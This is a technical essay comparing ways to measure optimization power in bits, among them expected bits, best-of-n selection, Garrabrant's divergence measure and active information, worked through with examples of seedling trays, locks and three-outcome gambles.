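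When the outcomes come in steps, the likelihood needs a different formula and may have no peak. If only one outcome counts as success, as with the lock, the chance that at least one of N draws succeeds is 1 − (1 − t)^N, which keeps rising as N grows. One 20-bit success then gives only a lower limit on N, about 54,000 draws (15.7 bits) with 95% confidence. The fit is best with an unlimited number of draws, which in practice means a system that always succeeds.

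The model is most misleading for a weak controller. Suppose the watering system brings every tray exactly to the top-quarter cutoff for untended trays, so that it scores 2 bits each time. After 100 trays, the estimate of N is 3.5, with an interval of about 2.8 to 4.2. But a system that took the best of 3.5 random draws would miss the top quarter 37% of the time and reach the top 1% in about 3% of runs, and the watering system does neither. The extra runs narrow the interval for N, but they also show, as a single 2-bit result could not, that no value of N describes this system.

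## What happens when the bits are averaged over many runs?

No number of random draws describes the watering system, but its scores still have an average. The average of the outcome score over everything a system might bring about goes here by the name of expected bits:

expected bits = the sum, over all outcomes x, of q(x) × outcome score(x)

In *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel define this quantity for an action as the average of the outcome scores, weighted by each outcome's probability if the agent takes that action. The commenter who separated pressure from power under *Measuring Optimization Power* proposes the same measure. As written, that comment's formulas would give negative bits because they omit the minus sign, but the intention is clear.

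The commenter's erratic puzzle machine solves the puzzle (3 bits) with probability r and otherwise leaves it in the second-best state (2 bits), so its expected number of bits is 2 + r. Laplace's estimate of r = 2/5 gives 2.4 bits, while the three observed runs averaged 2.33.

The new measure still adds up across independent problems, as the outcome score does, provided that the score for several problems is the sum of the separate scores. The commenter wasn't sure of this, but it follows because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. It holds even if the system's successes on different problems are correlated. Ten runs of an unchanged machine therefore have ten times the expected bits of one run, and dividing by ten gives the figure for one run.

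### Doing nothing scores more than zero

A system that does nothing has q equal to p, so in the example with eight equally likely states, its expected bits are the plain average of the eight scores, which range from 0 bits for X0 to 3 bits for X7. That average is 1.09 bits. With two equally likely outcomes it is 0.5 bits, and with a hundred it is 1.40 bits.

Without an optimizer, the average over many runs approaches 1/ln 2, or about 1.44 bits, if outcomes are continuous. In each run, t is the default probability of doing at least as well as the result. Whatever the shape of the default distribution, t is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average of −ln t over that range is 1, and dividing by ln 2 converts it to bits.

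Ties between outcomes do affect the average. Suppose a tray of seedlings is judged only on whether it reaches the condition of the best quarter of untended trays. An untended tray then averages 0.5 bits, and a watering system that succeeds 95% of the time averages 1.9. If every small difference in condition counts instead, an untended tray averages 1.44 bits. The watering system still averages 1.9 if it brings 95% of trays exactly to the top-quarter cutoff and the rest die. Its lead over doing nothing shrinks from 1.4 bits to less than half a bit, although it treats the seedlings exactly as before.

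A slightly weaker controller, which brings every tray to a condition better than 60% of untended trays, scores −log₂ 0.4 = 1.32 bits each time, less than the 1.44 bits that leaving the trays alone averages. A system that gets the same result every run has to reach the top 37% (a fraction 1/e) of default outcomes to match doing nothing. In the eight-state example, a system that always reaches X4 scores 1 bit, slightly less than a random pick averages, even though X4 ranks above the average state.

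The baseline also adds up across runs. Ten untended trays total 14.4 bits on average, and they reach 20 bits or more about 12% of the time. The one-in-a-million figure for the watering system's record is the chance that all ten untended trays reach the top quarter, which is a much narrower event than totaling 20 bits. Statisticians allow for this accumulation when they combine p-values from several experiments. Longer records are still informative, since a hundred untended trays would average 2 bits or more only about once in 4,000 attempts.

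One fix is to subtract what would have happened anyway. For systems whose state tends to move up or down the ordering by default, Altair's *Draft* on a toolbox for studying optimization defines "counterfactual optimization" as the change in score along one trajectory minus the average change over a set of starting conditions. A similar subtraction applied to expected bits gives doing nothing a score of zero. But it lowers the score of every system facing the same default by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same, and the controller that always beats 60% of untended trays still scores below doing nothing, at −0.12 bits.

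A comment under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* suggests a different subtraction, modelled on relative entropy, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It starts with a system's expected bits and subtracts the average score its results would have if q were the default distribution. Doing nothing then scores zero, and a perfectly steady system keeps all its bits because its results have no spread. However, a system that always produces X0, the worst state, also scores zero. A system that tosses a coin between X0 and X1 scores −0.40 bits, although it never does worse than the one that always produces X0.

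### Taking the best of n draws

Expected bits have a simple formula for a system that draws n options at random from a continuous default distribution and keeps the best:

expected bits = Hₙ / ln 2, where Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n

Measured in natural logarithms, each draw's score has the same distribution as the lifetime of a light bulb that lasts one year on average and whose chance of failing doesn't change with age. The best of n draws is then like the last of n bulbs to fail. While all n bulbs are burning, the first failure comes after 1/n of a year on average. The next takes another 1/(n − 1) of a year, and so on until the last bulb, which takes a full year. These average waits add up to Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, and dividing by ln 2 converts the total to bits.

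| Number of draws | Expected bits |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.44 |
| 2 | 2.16 |
| 8 | 3.92 |
| 32 | 5.86 |
| 1,024 | 10.83 |
| 1,048,576 | 20.83 |

For large n, the result is very nearly log₂ n + 0.83, so each doubling of the number of draws adds about one bit. A system that takes the best of 1,024 draws, which is 10 bits' worth, scores 10.8 bits. Subtracting the 1.44 bits that a system scores for doing nothing leaves 9.4. Neither score is exactly 10, but the difference hardly matters for strong selectors.

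Averaging the scores is a reasonable way to estimate n, though not the most precise. With large n, a single run's score has a standard deviation of about 1.85 bits, so the average of 100 runs has a standard error of about 0.19 bits. Clifford and Cosma's method, which averages the default probabilities instead, reduces this to 0.14 bits, but one bad run distorts an average of probabilities much more than an average of scores.

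When scores are averaged, a few spectacular runs can outweigh many poor ones. The next table compares five ways of looking after seedlings. The erratic gardener grows a one-in-a-million tray (20 bits) in one run out of eight and kills the seedlings in the other seven.

| Method | Chance of reaching the top quarter | Expected bits |
|---|---|---|
| Always better than 60% of untended trays | 0% | 1.32 |
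| No care at all | 25% | 1.44 |
| Always exactly at the top-quarter cutoff | 100% | 2.00 |
| Best of two random draws | 44% | 2.16 |
| Erratic gardener | 12.5% | 2.50 |

Someone who needs a decent tray every week should choose the method that always reaches the cutoff, but that method ranks third on expected bits. Averaging solves the problem of the guesser at the lock, whose expected bits are practically zero, as they are for doing nothing. But a lucky selector that gets 20 bits one time in eight still averages 2.5 bits, more than a weak controller can score.

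### Three outcomes in the wrong order

Expected bits can rank every option backwards, even with only three outcomes. Suppose the outcomes are equally likely by default and have utilities 0, 3 and 4. One system always produces the middle outcome, while another produces the worst or the best with equal probability.

| System | Expected utility | Expected bits |
|---|---|---|
| Always the middle outcome | 3 | 0.585 |
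| Nothing (each outcome 1/3 of the time) | 2.33 | 0.723 |
| Coin toss between worst and best | 2 | 0.792 |

The middle outcome scores log₂(3/2) = 0.585 bits, because the default does at least that well two times in three. The best outcome scores log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits, and the coin toss averages half of that. Anyone with these utilities would prefer the middle outcome to doing nothing, and doing nothing to the coin toss. Expected bits rank the three in the opposite order.

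This happens because averaging turns the outcome scores into utilities. The expected bits of a gamble are its expected utility for a person who values the three outcomes at 0, 0.585 and 1.585. That person would give up a guaranteed middle outcome for a gamble between the best and worst outcomes if the chance of the best were more than 37%. A person with utilities 0, 3 and 4 would need a chance of more than 75%.

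These implied utilities also depend on p. Suppose the default produces the middle outcome 98% of the time and the best and worst outcomes 1% of the time each. The middle outcome now scores only 0.0145 bits and the best one 6.64. A system that delivers the best outcome 1% of the time and the worst outcome otherwise averages 0.066 bits, more than four times the score of a system that always delivers the middle one. But how attractive a gamble is shouldn't depend on what would have happened if nobody had acted, as long as the gamble and its alternative stay the same.

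Small changes in utility also cause problems. Raising the middle outcome's utility from 3 to 3.999 changes no scores. When it reaches 4, the middle and best outcomes tie, and the best outcome's score falls from 1.585 to 0.585 bits. The coin toss's score falls to 0.29 bits, well below that of the always-middle system.

One possible defence is that optimization should measure how hard a result is to achieve, not how desirable it is. Robbing someone at gunpoint and getting away with it may be harder than earning more money in a menial job. This defence seems fair for a single result. It is less convincing for the coin toss, which produces the worst outcome half the time while the default produces it only a third of the time, because getting the worst outcome more often isn't difficult.

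### Armstrong's argument against averaging

Armstrong had made a similar objection in 2012, and it applies to more than plain averages. He considered the eight equally likely states with utilities 0 to 7, and a system with a 50% chance of reaching X4 and a 50% chance of reaching X7. X4 scores 1 bit and X7 scores 3, so the average is 2 bits, the same as for a system that always reaches X6. The first system's expected utility is 5.5 and the second's is 6, so giving them equal scores looks nearly right.

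If X7's utility is raised to ten trillion, its score stays at 3 bits, so the gamble still averages 2 bits and ties with X6. But the gamble's expected utility is now about five trillion, while X6's utility is still 6. If X6's utility is then raised to ten trillion minus one, it is almost twice the gamble's expected utility, yet the two still tie at 2 bits.

A different way of averaging can't help. Any rule that calculates a gamble's bits from the probabilities and bits of its outcomes must rank the gamble the same way relative to X6 in both cases, because the ordering and the default distribution are the same. That ranking will be badly wrong in at least one of the cases.

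Armstrong also ruled out treating the score as a kind of entropy, a comparison Yudkowsky had made. The entropy of a mixture is the average entropy of its parts plus the uncertainty about which part is present, here one bit. The gamble would then score 3 bits, the same as reaching X7 with certainty, although it reaches X7 only half the time.

His last attempt was to treat gambles as outcomes. Each probability distribution over the eight states is a point in a space, and a gamble's score depends on what share of that space is at least as good. The certainty of X7 is a single point that is better than all the others, so its share is zero and its score is infinite. If one still averages the scores, a system that has a 1 in 10^1000 chance of reaching X7 and otherwise ends in X0 also scores infinity, and so scores higher than X6.

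A commenter answered that the infinity is harmless because no real system achieves absolute certainty, and proposed dropping the averaging but keeping the space of gambles. A gamble's score is then minus the logarithm of the share of gambles with at least as high an expected utility. In the three-outcome example, a quarter of all gambles are at least as good as getting the middle outcome for certain, so that option scores 2 bits. Two thirds are at least as good as the coin toss, which scores 0.585 bits. The ranking now agrees with expected utility by construction. The drawbacks are that the calculation needs utilities, and that spreading weight evenly over all possible gambles doesn't describe what would happen by default.

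In another reply, a commenter attributed the difficulty to mixing preferences with utilities, and suggested there may be two kinds of optimization power, one based on preferences and one on utilities, each useful for different purposes. On this view, it is not a paradox that the bits stay the same when X7's utility is raised to ten trillion, because they measure position in an ordering. Someone who cares about the size of the utility should use a measure that includes it.

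A comment under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* recommends giving up bits and offers two other measures. The first divides the improvement in expected utility over the default by the standard deviation of utility under the default. The second divides the same improvement by the gap between the default's expected utility and the best possible utility. In the three-outcome example, always producing the middle outcome scores 0.39 standard deviations on the first measure and 40% on the second. The coin toss scores −0.20 standard deviations and −20%, and doing nothing scores zero on both. The first measure requires a finite standard deviation, and the second requires that a best possible utility exists. Both are little more than expected utility on a new scale. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel later proved that this is true of any measure that averages over outcomes and meets a few other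 natural conditions. A proposal by the researcher Scott Garrabrant avoids this by not averaging over outcomes.

### Can an ordering rank gambles at all?

Bagiński, in *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024), argues that problems arise once outcomes are uncertain. He compares an agent that reaches the best or the third-best state, each with probability 0.5, with an agent that has the same odds of reaching the second-best or the fourth-best. He says a preference ordering alone doesn't determine which agent optimizes more, and that the comparison requires numbers for how much better each state is than the next.

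This is too strong as a general claim, because an ordering settles some comparisons. Suppose the second agent reaches the second-best state with probability s. If s is at most 0.5, the agent that gets the best or third-best state is at least as likely to reach any given level of the ordering. Economists call this stochastic dominance, and it means that everyone who shares the ordering should favour that agent, whatever their utilities. In such cases, that agent's expected bits are also at least as high, because a better state never has a lower score.

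If s is more than 0.5, Bagiński is right. With s = 0.9 and utilities of 3, 2, 1 and 0 from best to fourth-best, the agent that gets the best or third-best state has an expected utility of 2, and the other agent has 1.8. If the second-best state has a utility of 2.9 instead, the first agent still has 2, but the other has 2.61. The same thing happens with money. Given a choice between $1,500 and a coin toss for either $100 or $10,000, someone who values dollars should take the coin toss, and someone who values the logarithm of dollars should take the $1,500, even though both prefer more money to less.

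An ordering also lets us compare quantiles, such as the median or worst result, which Bagiński considers for results spread over time. But comparing medians doesn't account for how bad the bad results are, and comparing only the worst results leaves out all the others.

So one needs numbers, which an ordering doesn't supply. One could number the states 0, 1, 2 and so on from the worst upward, but Bagiński calls this an unjustified hack and prefers the bits. A reference agent, perhaps one that does nothing, supplies the default distribution, from which each state gets its outcome score. But an agent that maximizes the sum of these scores over time is maximizing a reward, like any agent in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical rewards. Bagiński doubts that a purely ordinal notion of optimization is of much use, since nearly all interesting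 environments appear to be uncertain.

Altair defends orderings by distinguishing optimization from agency. In a discussion under *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, he describes five states ranked A < B < C < D < E and an agent that starts in C. The agent can take a 30% chance of B and a 70% chance of D, or a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of E. To choose, it has to decide how much better some states are than others, such as E than D. Gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, involves no such choice because it just moves in the direction that reduces an error. Natural selection doesn't either, since it produces random mutations and some of the mutants die. Altair concludes that agents need utilities but optimization needs only an ordering. He adds that he has worked entirely with deterministic systems, which follow a single path, so the question of how often something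 happens doesn't arise.

In his example, if the five states have evenly spaced utilities from 0 to 4, both gambles have an expected utility of exactly 2.4. If the states are equally likely by default, the gamble on B or D has 1.02 expected bits and the gamble on A or E has 1.39. Expected bits therefore favour the riskier gamble, although the ordering of the states doesn't determine which gamble is better.

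MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel were only partly persuaded. According to one reply, even a ball rolling down a hill might have something like a utility function. If the ball gets stuck in a large hole twice as often as in a medium one and ten times as often as in a small one, those frequencies could serve as weights. According to the same reply, though, it would be somewhat circular to infer the weights from a system's behaviour and then use them to measure how well it optimizes.

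Altair's argument works for a finished result, where there is no gamble to evaluate, and for describing a process that never weighs risks itself, but it doesn't cover comparing systems over many runs. A person deciding whether the watering system is stronger than the erratic gardener has to weigh a 95% chance of a tray in the top quarter against a one-in-eight chance of a one-in-a-million tray. The person is choosing between gambles, even if neither system ever made such a choice. Neither gamble dominates the other, so the person can't decide from the ordering of trays alone, but can choose by utility or by bits.

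## Can the whole distribution of results be scored at once?

Expected bits score each outcome separately and then average the scores, so a coin toss between the worst and best outcomes can score higher than a guaranteed middle one. Another approach compares the whole achieved distribution q with the default distribution p and produces a single number. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel listed the conditions they wanted such a number to meet, then proved that any measure meeting all the formal ones is a rescaled expected utility.

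### What a measure should do

Six of their conditions are formal.

| Condition | What it requires | Do expected bits meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Continuity | Tiny changes in p, q or the utilities change the score only slightly | No |
| Scaling | Multiplying all utilities by a positive constant changes nothing | Yes |
| Translation | Adding a constant to all utilities changes nothing | Yes |
| Zero for no gain | The score is 0 if q and p have the same expected utility | No |
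| Strict monotonicity | Of two systems, the one with higher expected utility scores higher | No |
| Convex-linearity | The score of a mixture is the mixture of the scores | Yes |

The seventh condition, which is informal, is that the measure should be "interesting and not weird". It should lead to insights that are hard to reach from utilities alone, and it shouldn't depend strongly on irrelevant facts, such as the existence of a terrible outcome that never happens.

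Convex-linearity matters most here. Suppose someone tosses a coin every morning to decide which of two watering systems to run that day. Under a convex-linear measure, this arrangement scores exactly halfway between the two systems. In general, for any λ between 0 and 1,

score(λq₁ + (1 − λ)q₂) = λ × score(q₁) + (1 − λ) × score(q₂)

Every distribution over a finite set of outcomes is a mixture of distributions that each produce one outcome with certainty. For example, a system that produces X with probability 0.3 and Y otherwise is a 30:70 mixture of "always X" and "always Y". A convex-linear measure therefore scores any distribution as the probability-weighted average of its scores for the certain outcomes. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel wanted this property because it holds in information theory, where the entropy of a random variable is the average information content of its outcomes.

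### Why the conditions give back expected utility

The proof uses convex-linearity, which makes the measure an average of scores c(x), one for each outcome x. The three outcomes from before are equally likely by default and have utilities 0, 3 and 4. A gamble with a 75% chance of the best outcome and a 25% chance of the worst has an expected utility of 3, the same as the middle outcome.

The gamble and the middle outcome must therefore have the same score. If one scored higher, mixing a very small chance of the worst outcome into it would make its expected utility lower than the other's but keep its score higher, which would violate strict monotonicity. So c(middle) = 0.75 × c(best) + 0.25 × c(worst).

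The same argument works for any outcome between the worst and the best, so the scores lie on a straight line when plotted against utility. The line slopes upward because better outcomes must score higher. The condition that no gain scores zero then fixes the height of the line, and we get

score = k × (expected utility under q − expected utility under p)

The positive factor k can depend on p and on the utilities, but not on q. The scaling condition requires k to halve when all the utilities double.

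One valid choice is to divide by the gap between the best and worst utilities. In the example, always producing the middle outcome then scores 0.167 and the coin toss scores −0.083. The standard-deviation measure and the gap measure from the previous section's comment have the same form. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel suggest dividing by the utility difference between two fixed outcomes, but this works only if the first is better, because otherwise every improvement gets a negative score.

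Some proposals fail a single condition. In 2012, Altair suggested a measure based on how fast expected utility changes relative to its current size. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel adapt it by dividing the gain by the size of the default's expected utility. Always producing the middle outcome then scores 0.29. Adding 1 to every utility lowers the score to 0.2, so the measure breaks the translation condition.

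The conditions also have a technical problem, because no measure satisfies them unless they exclude complete indifference. By the scaling condition, shrinking all utilities toward zero leaves the score unchanged. At zero, the person is indifferent between all outcomes, so the score must be 0. Continuity would then force every score to be 0.

With that exception, any measure that meets the six conditions ranks systems exactly as expected utility does for a given default and set of preferences. Such measures can disagree only when they compare systems that face different defaults or pursue different goals. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel admit that a cleverly chosen k might still make those comparisons interesting, but they call their result moderately strong evidence against finding such a measure.

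### The smallest change that does as well

Scott Garrabrant's proposal drops convex-linearity. It starts with disturbance, meaning how much an action changes the world regardless of anyone's goals. An optimizer then gets credit for the smallest disturbance that would have done at least as well.

Garrabrant's measure of disturbance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the relative entropy mentioned earlier. For distributions a and b,

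D(a‖b) = the sum, over all outcomes x, of a(x) × log₂(a(x) ÷ b(x))

The Kullback–Leibler divergence D(a‖b) is the average number of bits of evidence per observation that favour a over b when a is the true distribution. It is zero only when a and b are identical, and it is infinite if an outcome has positive probability under a but zero probability under b. D(a‖b) and D(b‖a) usually differ.

If a system has higher expected utility than the default, its score is the smallest value of D(p‖r) among all distributions r whose expected utility is at least as high as the system's. If it has lower expected utility than the default, its score is minus the smallest value of D(q‖r) among all distributions r whose expected utility is at least as high as the default's. The size of a negative score therefore measures how large a change would be needed to bring the system back up to the default's expected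 utility.

In the three-outcome example, always producing the middle outcome gives an expected utility of 3. The smallest change to the default that matches this halves the chance of the worst outcome, from 1/3 to 1/6, and raises the chance of the best to 1/2. The divergence is 0.138 bits, which is the system's score. The coin toss has an expected utility of 2, below the default's 2.33. The smallest change that brings it up to the default raises its chance of the best outcome from 1/2 to 7/12, so it scores −0.020 bits. Garrabrant's measure therefore ranks the certain middle outcome above the coin toss, while expected bits rank the coin toss higher.

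Always producing the middle outcome disturbs the default by much more than 0.138 bits, because it rules out two of the default's three outcomes. But most of that change is unnecessary, since shifting a little probability from the worst outcome to the best gives the same expected utility.

The score of a mixture is no longer the weighted average of its components' scores. Suppose there are two outcomes, equally likely by default. A system that gets the good one 50% of the time scores 0, one that gets it 75% of the time scores 0.21, and one that gets it 90% of the time scores 0.74. A convex-linear measure would give the last system 0.33, because its gain over the default success rate is 1.6 times the second system's. Guaranteed outcomes still have scores, but those scores don't determine the score of a gamble between them.

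MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel find the measure interesting and not obviously weird, but it has three oddities.

The first concerns losses. They state that Garrabrant's measure always ranks systems by expected utility, but their proof spells out only the case of two gains, and there are counterexamples among losses. Let three equally likely outcomes have utilities 0, 4 and 9, so that the default averages 4.33. A system that always produces the middle outcome has an expected utility of 4 and scores −0.10 bits. A system with a 40% chance of the best outcome and a 60% chance of the worst has an expected utility of 3.6 but scores −0.02. The gamble scores better because a slight shift in its odds would bring it up to the default's average, whereas the steady system has no odds to shift. In a footnote, they offer another way to score a loss, as the smallest change to the default that would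 make it do as badly, and this removes the problem. It gives the coin toss in the earlier example −0.026 bits instead of −0.020.

The second oddity appears when success is certain. A system that always opens a lock scores infinity, even if the lock has a 50% chance of opening by itself, because staying shut is possible by default and impossible with the system. A system that opens the lock 99% of the time scores about 6.6 bits, whether the lock has a thousand settings or a trillion. For hard targets, the score is very nearly minus the logarithm of the failure rate, so it depends on reliability and hardly at all on difficulty.

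Finally, the scores don't add up across independent problems. Suppose a system produces the middle outcome in each of 100 independent runs, and the total utility is what counts. If scores added, it would score 100 × 0.138 = 13.8 bits. However, a distribution that follows the default 60% of the time and otherwise produces the best outcome in all 100 runs has an expected total of 300, as high as the system's, and its divergence from the default is at most log₂(1/0.6) = 0.74 bits. The system's score therefore can't exceed 0.74 bits, however many runs there are. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel left repeated optimization for future work.

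Reversing the order of the divergence and using the smallest D(r‖p) fixes the last two problems. A system that always opens a 20-bit lock scores 20 bits, and the scores of independent runs add up. A system that always produces the middle outcome scores 0.123 bits per run, so 100 runs score 12.3 bits.

### How improbable is the average?

A comment under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* suggests a simpler way to score a whole distribution, using the probability that a single run of the default achieves at least the system's expected utility. If utilities under the default follow a bell curve and the system raises the average by one standard deviation, that probability is about 16%, or 2.65 bits.

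The proposed measure agrees with Yudkowsky's when a system always gets the same result, but its score for a gamble depends on the sizes of the utilities as well as their ordering. Another commenter said that the two measures were the same and that the proposal used only the ordering, and the person who proposed it conceded too quickly. In the three-outcome example, the coin toss has an expected utility of 2, which the default reaches two times in three, so the toss scores 0.585 bits. If the best outcome had a utility of 100 instead of 4, the coin toss would have an expected utility of 50, which only the best outcome would reach. The score would rise to 1.585 bits with no change in the ordering.

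The measure's main weakness is that a system gets a positive score for doing nothing. When outcomes are symmetric around the average, as in a bell curve, the default does at least as well as its own average half the time, so doing nothing scores 1 bit. With lopsided outcomes the score can be much higher. The expected-result fix from the lottery objection uses the same calculation, and it gave a single blind guess at a 20-bit lock 20 bits. In the three-outcome example, doing nothing, the coin toss and the certain middle outcome all score 0.585 bits.

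The flaw comes from comparing a long-run average with a single run of the default. We can fix it by asking how likely the default's average over n runs is to reach the system's average over n runs. In the symmetric case, doing nothing still scores 1 bit, but that score covers all the runs together, so after 100 runs it is 0.01 bits per run. A system that is one standard deviation better than the default scores as follows.

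| Number of runs | Bits per run |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 |
| 10 | 1.03 |
| 100 | 0.77 |
| Unlimited | 0.72 |

Cramér's theorem gives the limit in the last row. It equals the smallest D(r‖p) among distributions r that do as well as the system, which is Garrabrant's measure with the divergence reversed. For the certain middle outcome, the limit is 0.123 bits, so each further run in a long record makes it about 0.123 bits less likely that the default would have averaged at least 3.

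The distribution r that achieves this minimum comes from multiplying each default probability by e^(θu), where u is the outcome's utility, and then rescaling the results so that they add up to 1. Statisticians call this exponential tilting. In the example, θ = 0.275 gives the three outcomes probabilities of 0.159, 0.363 and 0.478, with an average utility of 3. *Assessing, testing and estimating the amount of fine-tuning* (Díaz-Pachón and Hössjer, 2022) uses tilted distributions to model search algorithms, with θ representing how much information about the target the designer has built into the algorithm. With θ = 0 the algorithm follows the default, and as θ grows it concentrates on the best outcomes.

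### Scoring one target

Utilities can be hard to obtain, and many questions are only about whether a system hits a particular target. Let p(T) and q(T) be the probabilities of hitting the target T by default and with the system at work. Then

target gain = log₂(q(T) ÷ p(T))

This formula comes from writing about search algorithms, where it is called "active information". *Conservation of Information in Search* (Dembski and Marks, 2009) defines it as the difference between two scores. The first, −log₂ p(T), measures how hard the target is for a blind search to find. The second, −log₂ q(T), measures how hard it is for the search being evaluated.

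Their example is a lock with five wheels, each numbered from 0 to 9, and a person who has time for eight different tries. The chance of opening the lock by blind guessing is 8 in 100,000, or 13.6 bits. If the person knows that all five digits are even, only 3,125 combinations remain and the chance rises to 8 in 3,125, or 8.6 bits, a gain of 5 bits. *The Famine of Forte* (2016) interprets the gain geometrically. A search with a 5-bit gain succeeds as often as blind sampling from a space 32 times smaller, which in this example is the set of combinations with only even digits.

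A search that always succeeds gains all the bits of the target, one that does no better than chance gains none, and one that does worse than chance has a negative gain. If the person wrongly believes all the digits are odd, the lock never opens and the gain is minus infinity.

The formula has a controversial origin. William Dembski is a leading advocate of intelligent design, the view that an intelligent cause explains some features of living things better than natural processes do. *New Peer-Reviewed Pro-ID Article in Mainstream Math/Eng Literature* (Dembski, 2009) presented the search paper as support for that view. *The Search for a Search* (Dembski and Marks, 2010) extended the approach to finding a good search method.

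Critics of Dembski and Marks objected to both their vocabulary and their conclusions. Tellgren (2007), in *Comments on Dembski-Marks's "active information"*, pointed out that the success probability and its ratio to the blind probability were already natural measures, and that Dembski and Marks had taken their logarithms and renamed the results "information". A later criticism, *A peer-reviewed article that supports ID . . . or something else* (2009), argues that natural selection transfers information already present in how fitness varies between neighbouring genotypes, so it doesn't need to create that information.

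These objections don't count against the formula, which compares two probabilities and gives the same result whether the improvement came from a programmer, from natural selection or from a tip about even digits. The conclusion about design needs a further premise about where such improvements can come from, which the formula doesn't include. Tellgren's point also means that the name matters little, since taking a logarithm doesn't change which of two systems ranks higher on a given target.

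### What target gain corrects

Target gain handles the lucky guesser correctly. Díaz-Pachón and Hössjer describe one way to choose the target: run a search once, and let the target be every result at least as good as the one it found. The target gain for a second, independent run is then

target gain = outcome score of the first result − (−log₂ of the chance that the system does that well again)

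For the guesser at the 20-bit lock, both terms are 20 bits, so the gain is zero. For someone who knows the combination, the second term is zero, so the gain is 20 bits. Díaz-Pachón and Hössjer also show that the target gain is a log-likelihood ratio for an observer who learns only that the result was in the target. One such success therefore provides that many bits of evidence for this particular system over the default.

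According to *The Famine of Forte*, at most one in 2^b of all possible search strategies gains b bits or more on a given target. This is because the average chance of success over all strategies is the same as for blind search, so at most one strategy in 2^b can have 2^b times that chance. For example, at most about one strategy in a million gains 20 bits or more.

However, the ranking of systems can depend heavily on the target. An example is the ranking of the method that always brings seedlings exactly to the top-quarter cutoff against the erratic gardener, who grows a one-in-a-million tray one time in eight and otherwise kills the seedlings.

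| Target | Always at the top-quarter cutoff | Erratic gardener |
|---|---|---|
| Best half of untended trays | 1 bit | −2 bits |
| Best quarter | 2 bits | −1 bit |
| Best sixteenth | minus infinity | 1 bit |
| Best in a million (2^20) | minus infinity | 17 bits |

Neither column is wrong, but someone who reports a single target gain has already decided which trays count as good enough.

### Two systems on four measures

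In the next example, each system has its own target, and the only possible outcomes are a hit and a miss. A lucky selector's target has a default probability of 1 in 2^40 (about 1 in a trillion), but the selector hits it in only 1% of runs. A weak controller's target has a default probability of 1 in 4, and the controller hits it every time.

| Measure | Lucky selector | Weak controller |
|---|---|---|
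| Outcome score of a successful run | 40 | 2 |
| Target gain | 33.4 | 2 |
| Expected bits | 0.4 | 2 |
| Divergence D(q‖p) | 0.32 | 2 |

The four measures coincide for a system that never misses. They differ only in how they treat misses, and the selector misses 99 times out of 100. The outcome score of a success ignores these misses. Target gain subtracts log₂ 100 = 6.6 bits, and expected bits multiply the 40 bits by 1%. The divergence multiplies the 33.4 bits by 1%, then subtracts another 0.014 bits for the misses. The divergence row is also the average evidence an observer gets per run about whether the system is at work, so ten runs provide about 3 bits for the selector and 20 for the controller.

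Garrabrant's measure in its original order gives the selector 0.015 bits and the controller infinitely many. It therefore also favours the controller, but because it rewards the absence of failures, as already explained.

Target gain penalizes unreliability only lightly because it takes the logarithm of the success rate. Halving the success rate always lowers the score by exactly 1 bit, whether the rate falls from 100% to 50% or from one in a million to one in two million. With 40 bits available, the selector would still outscore the controller by that measure if it succeeded only once in 200 billion runs. It would have to succeed in more than 5% of runs to stay ahead on expected bits, and in more than about 6% to stay ahead on the divergence.

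A search can have a very large target gain and still be impractical, as an example from Dembski and Marks shows. A certain form of the protein cytochrome c has 113 amino acids, and there are 20 kinds of amino acid, so a blind search for one exact sequence has a difficulty of 491 bits. Knowing how often each amino acid occurs supplies 119 of those bits, but a search using this knowledge would still need about 10^112 tries.

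Subtracting the two probabilities instead of dividing them removes this leniency. *The Futility of Bias-Free Learning and Search* (2019) defines bias as a search algorithm's average success rate minus that of uniform random sampling. By this measure, the selector scores 0.01 and the controller 0.75. But the difference barely depends on how hard the target is. A machine that always opens a lock with a trillion settings scores almost 1, only slightly more than the controller.

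Whether the logarithm is too lenient depends on what happens after a miss. If trying again takes little effort and one success is enough, the selector's 1% success rate is excellent, because it needs about 100 tries on average where blind search needs about a trillion. Target gain is then the logarithm of the factor by which the number of tries falls. The 2009 criticism uses this interpretation for Richard Dawkins's "Weasel" program, which turns a random string into a line from *Hamlet* by mutation and selection. Typing at random would take about 10^40 tries and one version of the program takes about 728, a gain of about 124 bits. If every run has to succeed, as with a tray of seedlings that someone needs this week, this reduction doesn't help, because the selector still fails 99% of the time.

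### A one-in-a-billion chance

A discussion under the LessWrong post *if it looks like utility maximizer and quacks like utility* raises the same question. The post argues that evolution and markets produce things that resemble utility maximizers because they keep whatever succeeds. One commenter objected that this gives selection too much credit. Selection needs a success to preserve, and the commenter argued that even a one-in-a-billion chance of inventing agriculture or flight is already tremendous optimization power. In the commenter's example, a human mind inventing general relativity is "merely rare", but cats can't be made to invent it at all.

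The reply was that a mere possibility isn't optimization power. It argued that nothing counts as a success without a criterion for judging it, and that selection does the optimizing by raising some quantity on average, step by step. The reply also said that selection could get relativity out of cats too, given enough time, resources and cats, and that for processes other than selection, a useful concept of optimization power must include the rate of change.

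Target gain supports part of each position. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of flight being invented without a mind is 1 in 2^100. A person with a one-in-a-billion chance of inventing it then has a target gain of about 70 bits, which is tremendous. If a billion such people try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%, and the gain of the whole population is about 99 bits. The minds contribute 70 bits and the number of tries contributes the other 29, close to the log₂ M correction for a competition with M entrants.

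The reply is right that the target needs a criterion. Choosing that criterion after seeing which inventions survived is the same mistake as deciding afterwards that a mind wanted one particular sequence of coin tosses. The reply is also right that the individual gain doesn't indicate what will happen. In a population of a thousand people who each have the same 70 bits, the chance that anyone invents flight is one in a million.

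## What if the starting point or the environment changes between runs?

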